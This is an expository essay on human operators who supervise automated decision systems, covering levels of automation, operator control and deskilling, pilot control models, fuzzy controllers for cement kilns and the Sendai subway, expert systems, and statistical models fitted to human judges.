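# Human Operators in Automated Decision Systems: Agency, Skill and Control

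## The operator's job before and after automation

An automated decision system is a machine that selects, recommends or carries out decisions that a person would otherwise make. Examples include airliner autopilots, computers that regulate chemical plants, and software that marks suspicious spots on medical scans or scores applications for welfare benefits. Such a system seldom replaces the person entirely. The pilot, plant controller, clinician or caseworker stays on to watch it, and employers and regulators expect that person to step in when it goes wrong. Researchers in human factors, the branch of engineering that studies people working with machines, have studied for decades how well people do this job and how it affects them. People may lose skills they once had, be unable to use their right to overrule the machine, or stop feeling that the result is their doing.

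Designers have often built these systems by working out how skilled people decide and programming a computer to do the same. Whether this method affects the operator is a separate question from whether automation does, but the two are easy to confuse.

### Starting a turbine

A nuclear power plant boils water, and the steam drives a turbine. Andersson (2010), in *A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems*, examined the work of turbine operators in Swedish nuclear plants, including how they start a turbine in manual, step and automatic modes. Put simply, a valve that lets in steam controls the speed of the turbine's rotor.

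In a manual start-up, the operator reads the rotor's speed, compares it with the speed she wants, opens the valve a little, waits, and reads again. Engineers call this a control loop. She cannot open the valve wide, because metal that heats too fast distorts, and she has to take the rotor quickly through certain speeds at which it vibrates badly. After dozens of start-ups, she has learned from working the valve how long the speed lags behind it and what a normal vibration reading looks like, even if nobody set out to teach her.

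In a typical step mode, a computer carries out one step of the start-up sequence, such as bringing the rotor to an intermediate speed and holding it there while the metal warms, and then waits for the operator to approve the next. In a fully automatic mode, the computer runs the whole sequence and moves the valve itself, while the operator monitors speed, temperature and vibration on a screen.

Andersson describes automation as moving the primary control loop from the person to the machine. A secondary loop remains, because someone still has to check that the technology is doing the intended task. In this arrangement, called supervisory control, the machine acts while the person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes. Andersson quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge as saying that work "does not disappear, it takes new forms".

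An operator at the valve needs a mental picture of the turbine, but an operator at the screen also needs one of the computer, including what it is doing, what it will do next and how it reacts to an odd reading. Andersson points out that how good this picture has to be depends on the task. Approving a routine step requires very little knowledge, while finding out why the sequence has stopped halfway requires a detailed understanding of the plant's structure and processes, which the operator has to build from what the designers chose to display. Operators at two plants with exactly the same functions automated can therefore have quite different jobs if only one plant's display shows the computer's next move.

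Andersson uses "operator" to mean the person controlling the technical process, in the control room or out among the machinery. People also use the word more broadly for anyone responsible for a process or a stream of decisions that a machine partly or wholly carries out. A caseworker who signs off forty machine-scored applications a day is an operator in this broader sense, although she controls no physical machinery.

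### How much of the decision the machine takes

Definitions of automation differ in how much they let in. Andersson proposes a very broad one, the use of artefacts to make a task more effective, under which a carpenter's hammer sits at one end of a continuum and a nailing robot at the other. The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of the 2003 design standard of the US Federal Aviation Administration, is narrower: a device or system independently accomplishes a function that a person used to carry out. Under either definition one still has to say how much the machine has taken over, and for that most of the literature goes back to a scale of ten levels. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew it up for underwater vehicles and mechanical arms that a person works from a distance. Condensed, and following the later version that Raja Parasuraman,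 Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, it runs:

1. The computer gives no help; the operator decides and acts.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the operator approves.
6. It allows the operator a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always reports to the operator afterwards.
8. It acts, and reports only when the operator asks.
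9. It acts, and reports only when its own program calls for a report.
10. It selects and acts with no reference to the operator.

Starting the turbine by hand is level 1. The step mode is close to level 5, and the automatic mode is level 6 or 7, depending on whether the computer announces its moves in advance. The difference between levels 5 and 6 is larger than a single step suggests. At level 5 nothing happens until the operator acts, so inattention causes a delay, whereas at level 6 the action goes ahead unless she intervenes, so inattention is in effect agreement. The levels from 7 upwards differ mostly in what the operator is told, so the scale combines two separate matters, who acts and what the operator knows.

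Other scales divide the levels of automation differently. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, summarises a five-level scale that Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris used in 1995. The levels are no automation; decision support, in which the system makes suggestions; "consensual" operation, in which the system decides and acts with the operator's agreement; "monitored" operation, in which the operator can only veto; and full automation. "Level of automation" is a useful shorthand as long as the reader knows which scale an author is using.

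Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens thought a single number was too crude, since a machine may do nearly all of one part of a task and none of another. They divided the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. On the turbine, sensors that log vibration automate acquisition. A program that compares the log with past start-ups and predicts the reading five minutes ahead automates analysis. Choosing to hold the speed is decision selection, and moving the valve is action. One plant might automate most of the data gathering and analysis but leave the choice to the operator. Another might automate mainly the action, with a computer that moves the valve exactly as the operator tells it to.

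Parasuraman and his co-authors based the four stages on a simplified textbook account of human information processing, in which a person senses, perceives, decides and responds. They turned this account into a list of functions that a machine could perform. Real operators do not work through the stages in order. They act to find something out, or recognise a situation and its remedy at once. In a reply to David Kaber, the human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models of this type may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that their predictions can differ from what is observed in real life. The stages are still useful for listing what a machine does, but they are weaker as a theory of what the operator has left to do. A machine can also fit the scheme without imitating a person. A thermostat, for example, measures, compares and switches, but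 it was not modelled on anyone's judgement.

### Authority, control and the feeling of control

"Agency" is a slippery word in this literature. Følstad, Engen and colleagues (2017), in *Automation in Human-Machine Networks*, mean by it a capacity, what people or machines can do and achieve in the network they form together. Psychologists who write about the sense of agency mean a feeling. Lawyers and regulators tend to care about who has the right to decide. An operator's agency has at least these components:

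- Formal authority is the recognised right to decide or to overrule the machine.
- Effective control is the actual ability to notice a fault, understand it and change the outcome in time.
- Sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling an action and its result.

Suppose the plant's owner sets the automatic mode to level 6, so that a message appears before each increase in speed and the operator has ten seconds to cancel. One morning the vibration reading is slightly high. To judge whether it matters, she would have to compare two sensors, look up the last few start-ups and telephone a colleague in the turbine hall, which takes about three minutes. She has full formal authority, since the procedure lets her veto anything, but almost no effective control over this decision. She could cancel whenever she is in doubt, but she would be doing so without knowing whether anything was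 wrong, and her manager would object after a few false alarms. After two hundred uneventful start-ups, she may feel that she is running the turbine because it has always done what she wanted, while a colleague at the same desk may feel like a spectator, but these feelings don't change what either of them could do about a cracked blade.

The FAA standard has rules on both authority and control, and they conflict slightly. One rule, worded as a binding "shall", forbids automation that removes the user from command, because the user is responsible for the task and automation can fail. Another "shall" forbids systems from depending so heavily on automation, or on skills that automation has degraded, that people can no longer recover from an emergency or run the system by hand. The rule on overriding is only a "should". It advises against automation that can block the user's actions with no means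 of override, except when the user has too little time to decide. In the ten-second case, this exception would let a designer remove the veto as well. That has some merit, since the veto was worth little, but it resolves the mismatch between authority and control by reducing the user's authority. A longer window or a better display would instead increase the user's control.

Each component needs its own evidence. Researchers can determine formal authority from a procedure, contract or statute. To measure effective control, they have to introduce a fault, usually in a simulator, and see whether the operator changes the outcome in time. Counting vetoes is not enough, because an operator who never vetoes may have had nothing to object to. To assess sense of agency, researchers have to question the operator or use indirect psychological measures.

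Følstad and colleagues also argue that a machine can gain agency without the operator losing an equal amount. In a project on air traffic management, the developers they interviewed wanted software to take over small scheduling decisions so that controllers could attend to larger ones across several airports. If that worked, controllers would give up control of details in exchange for more control over the decisions that matter more, so any measure of an operator's control needs to specify which decisions it covers. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Of the 24 people consulted across the three case studies, 18 represented projects that were developing the systems, and they were largely describing what they hoped for.

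### Three meanings of losing skill

A turbine operator who no longer turns the valve by hand may become worse at it. This kind of deskilling is a decline in what a person can do unaided. To show it, a researcher needs to measure the operator's performance with the automation switched off on at least two dates. Ideally, the study would also include a comparison group that kept practising by hand, because age, fatigue and changes in training can also affect performance. Measurements taken with the automation running can hide the decline, since the operator and computer together may start turbines better than ever while the operator alone gets worse.

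Economists and sociologists usually use "deskilling" to mean a fall in the skill a job requires, regardless of what the worker can do. If learning to operate the valve took two years and learning to monitor the automatic mode takes six weeks, the job requires less skill as soon as the computer is installed, even though the operator is as skilled as before. The evidence for this kind of deskilling concerns the tasks in the job, how long a newcomer needs to learn them, and what qualifications the employer asks for. Automation can also increase the skill a job requires, if finding faults in a control computer is harder than turning a valve.

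The third case is the recruit who joins after the change and never learns to start a turbine by hand, because the machine does the work she would have practised on. This is failure to acquire skill. A before-and-after test misses it because the recruit had no ability to lose, and her unaided score may even rise a little over the years. Detecting it requires comparing people who learned with the machine to similar people who learned without it, with both groups tested unaided. A veteran whose skill has faded may recover it with some practice, but the recruit would have to learn it for the first time, and once the veterans retire there may be nobody left to teach her.

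### Knowing what is going on

To step in, an operator needs situation awareness as well as skill. Situation awareness is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. At the turbine desk, it means seeing that vibration has risen, recognising a failing bearing rather than the usual shudder at that speed, and expecting the machine to shut itself down within minutes. A mediocre operator who has been following closely can have this awareness when an excellent one who has just come back from a telephone call does not.

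Researchers use the term "out-of-the-loop performance problem" for slower or poorer intervention by someone who has been monitoring automation instead of acting. Experimenters have studied it by making automation fail while people monitor it. A bad takeover might come from faded skill or from poor awareness at that moment. Manual practice would help with faded skill but do little for poor awareness, which a better display might improve. Recording only how long the takeover lasted doesn't show which of the two caused the problem.

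Automation bias is following a machine's suggestion against other available evidence, or missing a problem the machine fails to flag. If the only vibration sensor is broken and the computer recommends more speed, an operator who agrees makes a mistake but shows no bias, because she has no evidence against the recommendation. If a second sensor on the same screen shows the trouble and she still follows the computer, her error may be automation bias. People also make errors without an automated aid, so the clean way to measure the bias is to compare their decisions on the same cases with and without the aid.

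### Two questions

The first question is whether supervising a machine reduces an operator's unaided skill, effective control or sense of agency. Answering it requires comparing people who work with the automation to people who work without it, or comparing the same people before and after it is introduced.

The second question is whether imitation adds to them. Imitation means building a machine to reproduce human decisions, either from a description of how people decide or from records of what they decided. Designers can choose whether to do this. The FAA standard advises them to start from the system's explicit goals and notes that automation need not do a task the way people did it by hand. The turbine computer could follow a sequence that engineers calculated from the properties of the metal, or it could reproduce the valve movements of the plant's best operators. The supervisor might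 have the same screen, the same ten seconds and the same right to veto in both cases. An imitating machine might be easier to supervise, because it does what she would have done and its errors look odd to her. It might equally be harder, if its familiar behavior makes her less watchful or it repeats mistakes she would have made herself. Finding out would require comparing two automated systems, one built by imitation and one not, with the same level of automation, equally good displays and the same failure rate. Comparing either system with manual operation would not settle the question.

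## Control models and rules that describe how operators decide

To build a machine that decides as an operator does, engineers need a description of how the operator decides. From the 1940s they wrote such descriptions as equations, and from the 1970s also as rules based on what operators said about their work. They used the equations mainly to design aircraft and displays for pilots who still flew the aircraft themselves, and they programmed the rules into computers that took over part of the operator's job.

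### The operator in the control loop

Two researchers writing for Britain's Aeronautical Research Committee in 1930 thought a mathematical treatment of piloted flight almost impossible, because pilots change their methods to suit each aircraft and the laws they might follow seemed "too numerous for a general analysis". During the Second World War, the English electrical engineer Arnold Tustin attempted a mathematical treatment of gunners aiming power-driven guns. He hoped to find a roughly linear relation between the error a gunner saw and the gunner's movement, because engineers already had a good theory of linear automatic controls. McRuer and Krendel recount this history in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (1974) and set out the crossover model, the best-known result of this line of work.

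The model comes from a task in which a screen shows the pilot only an error, the gap between a wandering target and the object she controls. She moves a stick to close the gap. The stick may set the object's position, speed or acceleration. McRuer and Krendel present recordings of one highly trained instructor pilot using several of these arrangements. When the stick set speed, the pilot moved it roughly in proportion to the error, about 0.14 seconds late. When it set acceleration, moving it in proportion to the error would have produced growing oscillations. The pilot instead responded to how fast the error was changing, about 0.43 seconds late.

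Because the pilot adapts in this way, the behaviour of pilot and machine together changes much less than the behaviour of either. Over the range of frequencies that matters most for stability, it is approximately

Y_p(jω) · Y_c(jω) = ω_c · e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

- ω is the frequency of a movement in radians per second. One full cycle per second is about 6.3 rad/s.
- Y_p describes the operator: how large a stick movement an error of frequency ω produces, and how late. Y_c describes the machine's response to the stick in the same way.
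- ω_c is the crossover frequency, at which the combined response is exactly as large as the error. The loop corrects slower errors well and much faster ones hardly at all.
- τ is the operator's effective delay in seconds. The factor e^(−jωτ) makes the response later without changing its size.
- j is the square root of −1, which engineers use to keep track of timing. Dividing by jω makes the response weaker at higher frequencies and a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, late.

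Suppose the crossover frequency ω_c is 4 rad/s and the delay τ is 0.2 seconds. At crossover, the delay adds a lag of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees. Together with the 90 degrees from the division by jω, this makes the correction lag the error by 136 degrees. If the lag reached 180 degrees, each correction would arrive half a cycle late and add to the error, and the oscillation would sustain itself. The phase margin is the difference, 180 − 136 = 44 degrees, or π/2 − ω_cτ in radians. If the operator responded more strongly with the same delay, ω_c would rise, and the margin would reach zero at about 7.9 rad/s.

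A weaker response is more stable but less accurate. If the target's movement is spread evenly over frequencies up to ω_i, well below ω_c, the average squared error is about (1/3)(ω_i/ω_c)² times the target's average squared movement. If ω_i is 1 and ω_c is 4, this factor is 1/48, so the typical error is about 14 percent of the typical movement. Halving ω_c doubles the typical error.

The same arithmetic shows how an equipment failure can change the pilot's task. A damper automatically steadies a craft, so that the stick in effect sets how fast it rotates. When a spacecraft's damper is off, the stick sets acceleration instead. With the instructor pilot's delay of 0.14 seconds, an ω_c of 4 gives a phase margin of 58 degrees. At the same ω_c, the delay of 0.43 seconds makes the margin negative, and the pilot has to bring ω_c below about 3.7 and switch to a different way of responding. For a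 similar change, from a stick that sets position to one that sets acceleration, McRuer and Krendel report that people noticed and began to correct within about a second, but oscillations of 6 to 20 seconds were still not uncommon. The researchers estimated both delays by eye from recordings of a single pilot, so the margins illustrate the mechanism but are no guide to pilots in general.

The formula covers only part of what pilots do. McRuer and Krendel use the term "remnant" for the rest of the pilot's output, which no linear relation to the error explains. In single-loop tasks, they attribute most of the remnant to random variation in the pilot's response. They need five to ten seconds of steady behaviour to make a meaningful measurement. They describe skilled control in three phases, and reacting to an error is only the first. In the second, a pilot who can see the target's path anticipates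 it. In the third, a pilot who knows the manoeuvre thoroughly runs through a prepared sequence of movements and checks the result from time to time.

Designers used the model to explain why a pilot and a new aircraft sometimes set each other oscillating, to compare displays and landing aids for aircraft carriers, and to predict how far an aircraft would stray when its stabilising equipment failed. A family of programs called Paper Pilot estimated the rating a test pilot would give an aircraft. MathWorks' *Pilot Models* still offers the crossover model as a block for simulations, and *Virtual Pilot Models* (2023) uses McRuer and Krendel's basic concepts of how a pilot works. In these uses, engineers adjusted the aircraft to suit the pilot, who still did all the flying, so modelling an operator did not yet mean building a machine to decide in her place.

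### An operator who does as well as she can

A pilot hovering an aircraft has several instruments to read and more than one thing to control. To extend the crossover approach to such tasks, an analyst had to judge which loops the pilot was closing. Kleinman and Baron (1971), in *Manned Vehicle Systems Analysis by Means of Modern Control Theory*, objected that this took intuition and a good deal of "artistry". Their alternative, the optimal control model, which they had published with William Levison in 1970, assumes that a well-trained and well-motivated operator does as well as her own limitations allow. The analyst specifies the machine, the disturbances, the display and what counts as good performance, and the model computes what such an operator would do. The computation has these blocks:

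1. The display supplies the quantities the operator can perceive, such as an error and its rate of change.
2. Observation noise adds random errors to them, because people read instruments imperfectly. An instrument that gets less of the operator's attention has more noise.
3. A delay stands for the time she needs to process what she perceives.
4. A Kalman estimator, a standard method of extracting the best estimate from noisy readings, combines the late, noisy observations with an internal model of the machine and of the disturbances acting on it.
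5. A predictor uses the same internal model to bring the estimate up to the present moment.
6. The control law multiplies each estimated quantity by a weight and adds the results to produce a command. The weights are those that minimise a cost.
7. Motor noise makes the movement imprecise, and a filter smooths it, because muscles cannot follow every command at once.

In a simple tracking task, an optimal control model might assume that the operator minimizes the average of e² + g(du/dt)², where e is the error, u is the stick position and g sets the penalty on rapid stick movements. A larger g describes an operator who moves the stick more gradually and tolerates more error.

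The noise in block 2 proved essential. Jerome Elkind and colleagues had earlier modeled the pilot of a hovering aircraft as an optimal controller. Their model predicted the strength of the pilot's responses to within a factor of two but predicted performance scores poorly, which Kleinman and Baron attributed mainly to its omission of the remnant.

Baron's *A Brief Overview of the Theory and Application of the Optimal Control* reviews the tests of the later version of the model. With nearly the same settings for human limitations, it reproduced people's behaviour with sticks that set position, speed and acceleration. In one study of landings on short runways, predictions made before the test data existed agreed very well with the results. In another, people controlled four independent systems at once while looking directly at only one of the displays. The model predicted their total score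 better than their score on each display. Baron's explanation is that shifting attention between the displays made little difference to the total, so people had no reason to find the ideal way to divide their attention.

Engineers applied the model to display design, control sticks in vibrating cockpits and the calculation rates that flight simulators need. They also used it for flight directors, instruments that compute a steering correction and show it to the pilot. The pilot still moves the controls, but the machine selects the action.

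Engineers also adapted the optimal control model to describe an operator who mostly watches. Gai and Curry kept the model's estimator but replaced its control law with a rule for deciding whether something had failed. Baron reports good agreement between predicted and observed detection times, including in a simulation of pilots monitoring an automatic approach. A later model, of one person on the ground supervising several remotely piloted vehicles, had not been tested experimentally when Baron wrote.

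All these versions assume that the operator has a perfect internal model of the machine. Baron counts this as a limitation because the assumption suits trained operators but causes problems with beginners. It also makes the models less useful for studying the effects of automation. If years of monitoring made an operator's understanding of the machine less accurate, the models would not show the change unless an analyst deliberately added the error. Baron's other main concern is the cost function, because operators may be pursuing a different goal from the one the theorist specified.

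### Fuzzy control from operators' rules

Both kinds of model need an adequate mathematical description of the machine, and engineers had none for some plants. A cement kiln is a long, slowly turning tube in which a flame heats ground rock until it fuses into lumps called clinker. According to *Method of controlling a rotary kiln during start-up*, a patent that describes kiln controllers from the Danish equipment maker F.L. Smidth, the first attempts at computer control used mathematical models of the kiln, but the results were disappointing and never reached the market. Meanwhile, operators ran kilns every day using instructions such as "if the kiln is slightly hot, reduce the fuel a little".

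Fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh developed in the 1960s, lets a computer use such instructions. In ordinary logic "the kiln is hot" is either true or false, whereas in fuzzy logic it can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (Mamdani and Assilian, 1999; first published in 1975) describes the experiment that brought the idea into control engineering. Mamdani and Assilian turned rules of thumb stated by a human operator into an automatic controller for a model steam engine. They had set out to study how a person might interact with a controller that learns, but the controller they built from the rules alone worked far better than they had expected.

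Suppose a kiln has two rules. If it is slightly hot, cut the fuel by 10 percent. If it is hot, cut the fuel by 30 percent. An engineer decides that 20 degrees above target is fully "slightly hot" and 40 degrees above is fully "hot", and that between these points one description fades into the other. At 26 degrees above target, "slightly hot" is then true to 0.7 and "hot" to 0.3. The computer weights each rule's output by its degree of truth:

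(0.7 × −10% + 0.3 × −30%) / (0.7 + 0.3) = −16%

At 27 degrees the command becomes −17 percent. With ordinary true-or-false rules it would stay at −10 percent up to some threshold and then jump to −30. Mamdani's early controllers also used graded descriptions for the outputs, which makes the arithmetic longer but follows the same principle.

The operator supplied the two rules but never gave the figure of minus 16 percent. The engineer chose the temperatures at which the words apply, the size of each cut and the method of blending the cuts. An operator who later supervises this controller may recognise its rules as her own but be unable to predict its exact commands.

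Mamdani (1977), in *Application of Fuzzy Logic to Approximate Reasoning Using Linguistic Synthesis*, describes the method as a way to reproduce a skilled operator's control procedure, and reports its use on pilot-scale plants and in practical settings. L. P. Holmblad and J.-J. Østergaard of F.L. Smidth did the main work on cement kilns. According to *Intelligent control system of an industrial lime kiln process*, the first experiments took place at a cement plant in 1978. Holmblad and Østergaard combined Mamdani's idea with rules of thumb for manual kiln control that Peray and Waddell had published in 1972. Some of the controller's rules therefore came from a published source, and may have differed from what the operators of a particular kiln did.

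F.L. Smidth sold its system from 1980. According to the patent, a considerable number of kilns used it, and the computer could usually control the kiln 85 to 90 percent of the time. By that figure, which comes from the manufacturer, operators were in charge for the equivalent of five to eight weeks a year on a kiln that never stopped. The figure does not show what happened during those weeks, but the patent treats starting a kiln as a separate problem that needs its own method, so the original system did not handle at least some of the difficult work.

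Skjøth (1984) describes a minicomputer installed on a 1,500-ton-a-day kiln at the Oregon Portland Cement Company. It took over the coordinating actions that operators had performed, such as adjusting several settings together when kiln conditions changed. The designers used statistics to estimate how changes in one quantity relate to changes in another, then applied corrective rules stated in words. Skjøth reports smaller fluctuations and steadier operation, and counts it as a gain that decisions depended less on the differing philosophies of individual operators. A controller of this kind imitates a standardised operator, so operators who used to run the kiln in their own way have to supervise a method that is not their own.

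Kiln makers later tried controllers that rely on predictive models and machine learning. World Cement's *High level control in cement production* describes a 2001 controller that used a camera to analyse the flame and ran a kiln for more than 24 hours without manual intervention. If a single day without intervention was worth reporting, operators were probably still stepping in often. According to the same article, many companies have since gone back to fuzzy control because it is more robust.

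### The Sendai subway

The most famous fuzzy controller drives trains, and *A Fuzzy Control for Train Automatic Stop Control* (Yasunobu, Miyamoto and Ihara, 2002) presents its design for the hardest part of the job, stopping at the right place in a station without jolting the passengers. A train's response to its brakes is uncertain and nonlinear, and the controller has to balance safety, comfort and accuracy. The subway in Sendai, Japan, has used the approach since it opened in 1987.

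Unlike the controller on the steam engine, the Sendai controller predicts what would happen at each brake setting it could choose. It then judges the predictions against rules drawn from skilled drivers, such as "if keeping the present setting will stop the train accurately, keep it", and applies the rule that fits best. The rules reflect the drivers' sense of what makes a good stop, but the computer calculates where the train will stop. The controller therefore only partly imitates a driver, which makes it hard to use as evidence for any claim about the effects of imitation. The developers' results for the stopping controller also come from simulation.

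Sendai kept a driver in the cab. On Japanese lines where one person runs the whole train, the driver checks the stopping position, opens the doors, watches passengers get off and on, closes the doors, looks along the platform again and starts the train. When a computer drives between stations, the driver still has these duties and must also deal with anything unusual. Fujiwara, Tanaka and colleagues, who describe the equipment for a subway line in Fukuoka designed for fully automatic operation, point out that removing the driver takes much more than automating the train's movement. The system also has to protect passengers when abnormal events occur. At Sendai, the rules replaced the skill of smooth braking, which drivers learn by repetition, and left the driver responsible for the exceptions.

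### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that draws conclusions by linking many if-then rules, which its builders usually obtain by interviewing specialists. Fuzzy controllers are closely related, and F.L. Smidth's patent describes its kiln control as an expert-system approach. But most expert systems were used for diagnosis and planning, not continuous control.

A knowledge engineer asks a specialist to talk through typical cases, writes down rules, tests them on further cases and returns with the mistakes. A turbine operator, for example, might first say that she holds the speed when vibration rises. The engineer writes a rule to hold the speed if vibration is above normal. In the next test case, the rotor is passing through a speed at which it always shakes, and holding there would be the worst thing to do, so the engineer adds a condition to the rule. In another case, the reading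 jumps instantly from normal to maximum, and the operator says that no bearing fails like that, so the sensor must be broken. The engineer adds a second condition and a new rule about sensors. Each correction improves the program, but neither the engineer nor the operator can tell how many exceptions remain.

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. One rule stated that if an organism stains gram-positive, is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that it is a streptococcus. The program worked backwards from the choice of treatment. To choose a drug, it had to identify the organism, and to do that it needed the stain result. If no rule could supply the result, the program prompted the doctor for it.

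MYCIN never entered routine clinical use, so its effect on doctors' everyday work is unknown. Its design left the doctor to examine the patient, decide which findings were reliable, type them in, and accept or reject the advice. On the ten-level scale, this is level 4, where the computer suggests one option. A program that controlled the turbine by such rules would leave the operator less to do, because instruments could supply most of the facts, but somebody would still have to notice situations the rules did not cover.

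### What rules leave out

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A person can recognise a face among thousands without being able to say how. This is called tacit knowledge. If operators depend on it, interviewers will miss part of what they know.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that experts do not normally decide by following rules. They described five stages of skill. A novice follows rules that ignore context, such as changing gear at a given speed. An advanced beginner starts to notice features of real situations, like the sound of the engine. A competent performer chooses a plan and decides what matters for it. A proficient performer sees at once what matters but still works out what to do, while an expert sees at once what to do. On their account, an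 expert who states her rules is going back to those she learned as a beginner and no longer uses, so a program built from them might become competent but not expert.

Operators may follow rules that they cannot report, in which case engineers could try to infer the rules from what the operators do. Experts may instead follow no rules at all, as the Dreyfus brothers held, but a program could still match their results by other means. The Sendai controller, for example, calculates a stopping point that a driver judges by feel. It may also be impossible to list every circumstance that could matter. This most directly affects the person who supervises the machine, because she has to handle the circumstances missing from the list.

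There is evidence that rules taken from people can perform at least as well as experts. In a test that Victor Yu and colleagues published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had chosen them. They rated as acceptable 65 percent of the choices made by MYCIN, a rule-based program, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for five Stanford faculty members who specialised in infectious disease. Ten cases are few, and people had already turned each patient into a list of facts, which is where much of the tacit skill may lie.

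The kilns fit the objection better, since the computer ran them most of the time and people ran them the rest. But they are still weak evidence for it, because people may have to take over a kiln when an instrument has broken or when nobody has yet written the rule. Neither reason involves knowledge that cannot be put into words.

Engineers can also derive rules from a skilled operator's recorded actions instead of asking the operator to explain them. *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems* (Lee, 1990) lists this among the ways to derive fuzzy rules. Machine tool makers had earlier recorded a machinist's movements and played them back, and later programs learned directly from large records of human decisions. Such records can include responses the operator could not have described, but they show what the operator was reacting to only if an instrument recorded that too.

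## Machines fitted to recorded human decisions

Engineers can also model an operator's decisions without interviewing her. If her decisions are on record, along with the information she had at the time, a computer can search for a formula that reproduces them. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces the idea to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, who suggested using linear models to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind". Psychologists took up the idea seriously in the 1950s and 1960s and found that a formula fitted to a person's judgements often predicted better than the person did.

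### Statistical models of a judge

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had looked at the personality-test results of 861 psychiatric patients and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The ratings could be compared with the hospitals' diagnoses, which classed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic.

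The test gave 11 scores per patient. For each psychologist, Goldberg used linear regression to find the 11 weights that brought the weighted sum of the scores as close as possible to that psychologist's ratings. These weights are the model of the psychologist. Goldberg did not use the patients' diagnoses to choose them.

Goldberg then compared the psychologists and their models by validity, the correlation between a set of ratings and the diagnoses. A validity of 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance. The typical psychologist scored 0.28 and the typical model 0.31. The difference is small, but 86 percent of the models did better than the psychologists they were modeled on. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, the models did better in 72 percent of the comparisons. Psychologists call replacing a judge with her own model "judgmental bootstrapping",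 which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method called bootstrapping.

### The lens-model equation

The explanation comes from an equation based on the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who thought of people as viewing the world through a lens of imperfect cues. Ledyard Tucker gave it this form in 1964:

r_a = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

- r_a is the judge's validity, the correlation between her judgements and the true outcomes.
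- R_e is how well the best possible weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcomes. It describes the task and has nothing to do with the judge.
- R_s is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge's own judgements.
- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is 1 if the judge's weights lead to the same predictions as the best ones.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, in the outcomes on one side and in the judgements on the other. It is positive if the judge knows something useful that her weighted sum does not express.

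Suppose a turbine operator rates the bearing wear in many turbines from their recorded readings, and mechanics later open the turbines and measure the wear. Let G be 0.9, R_e 0.7, R_s 0.75 and C zero. The second term is then zero, and her validity is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.47. A model fitted to her ratings applies her weights the same way every time, so its R_s is 1 and its validity is G · R_e = 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. A formula fitted directly to the mechanics' measurements would reach 0.70. Copying the operator therefore removes most of the shortfall, and the remaining 0.07 is due to her weights being slightly wrong.

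The model improves on the operator because she is inconsistent. She may rate the same readings differently on Monday and Friday because she is tired or has just seen a bad bearing elsewhere. These fluctuations are unrelated to the wear, so they can only reduce her accuracy. A regression over hundreds of ratings largely averages them out and keeps the consistent pattern in her judgments.

R_s can also be low because the operator knows something the regression cannot capture. Strong vibration is normal at certain rotor speeds and alarming at others, and an operator who allows for this is following a good rule that a weighted sum of speed and vibration cannot express. She may also have listened to the turbine, whose sound was not recorded. In both cases the regression discards this knowledge along with the noise. If C were 0.5 in the example, her validity would be about 0.71, and replacing her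 with her model would make the predictions worse. She and the model would predict equally well if C were one third. A more flexible model, such as a neural network, could learn that the meaning of vibration depends on speed. It could not learn from the sound unless some recorded reading happened to vary with it.

With the same numbers, an operator supervising a model fitted to her own decisions would often disagree with it, because R_s, the correlation between her judgements and the model's, is 0.75. Always replacing the model's rating with her own lowers the validity from 0.63 back to 0.47 if C is zero, but raises it to 0.71 if C is 0.5. She cannot tell from the disagreements alone which case applies, so somebody has to check the actual condition of the bearings.

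### How large the gain is

In Goldberg's data the two effects nearly cancelled out. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, R_e 0.46, R_s 0.77 and C 0.08. Replacing the psychologist with the weighted sum gained about 0.07 by removing inconsistency and lost nearly 0.05 by discarding useful judgement that the sum could not express, which leaves the gain of about 0.03.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected results from 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers and found a larger difference. The judges' mean validity was 0.55, and the mean for their models, calculated as G · R_e, was 0.64. Most of the tasks came from laboratories, and, as the researchers acknowledge, this kind of calculation does not replace testing the models on new cases. The models' advantage was smaller when people had to work out the cues themselves than when an experimenter supplied them.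 C averaged 0.13 in tasks where people found or assessed their own cues and 0.03 where they did not, which suggests that the judges were using information the researchers had not recorded.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies covering 52 tasks, and models fitted to people's judgments did better than the people in 42 of the tasks. The average gain in validity was 0.07. It was 0.12 for novices, most of them students, and 0.03 for experts, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.10. The researchers did not consider this clear evidence of a difference between experts and novices. Still, operators are experts, and for experts the data are compatible with no gain. Most of the judges in these studies worked from written profiles, so someone had already decided which facts mattered and turned them into numbers.

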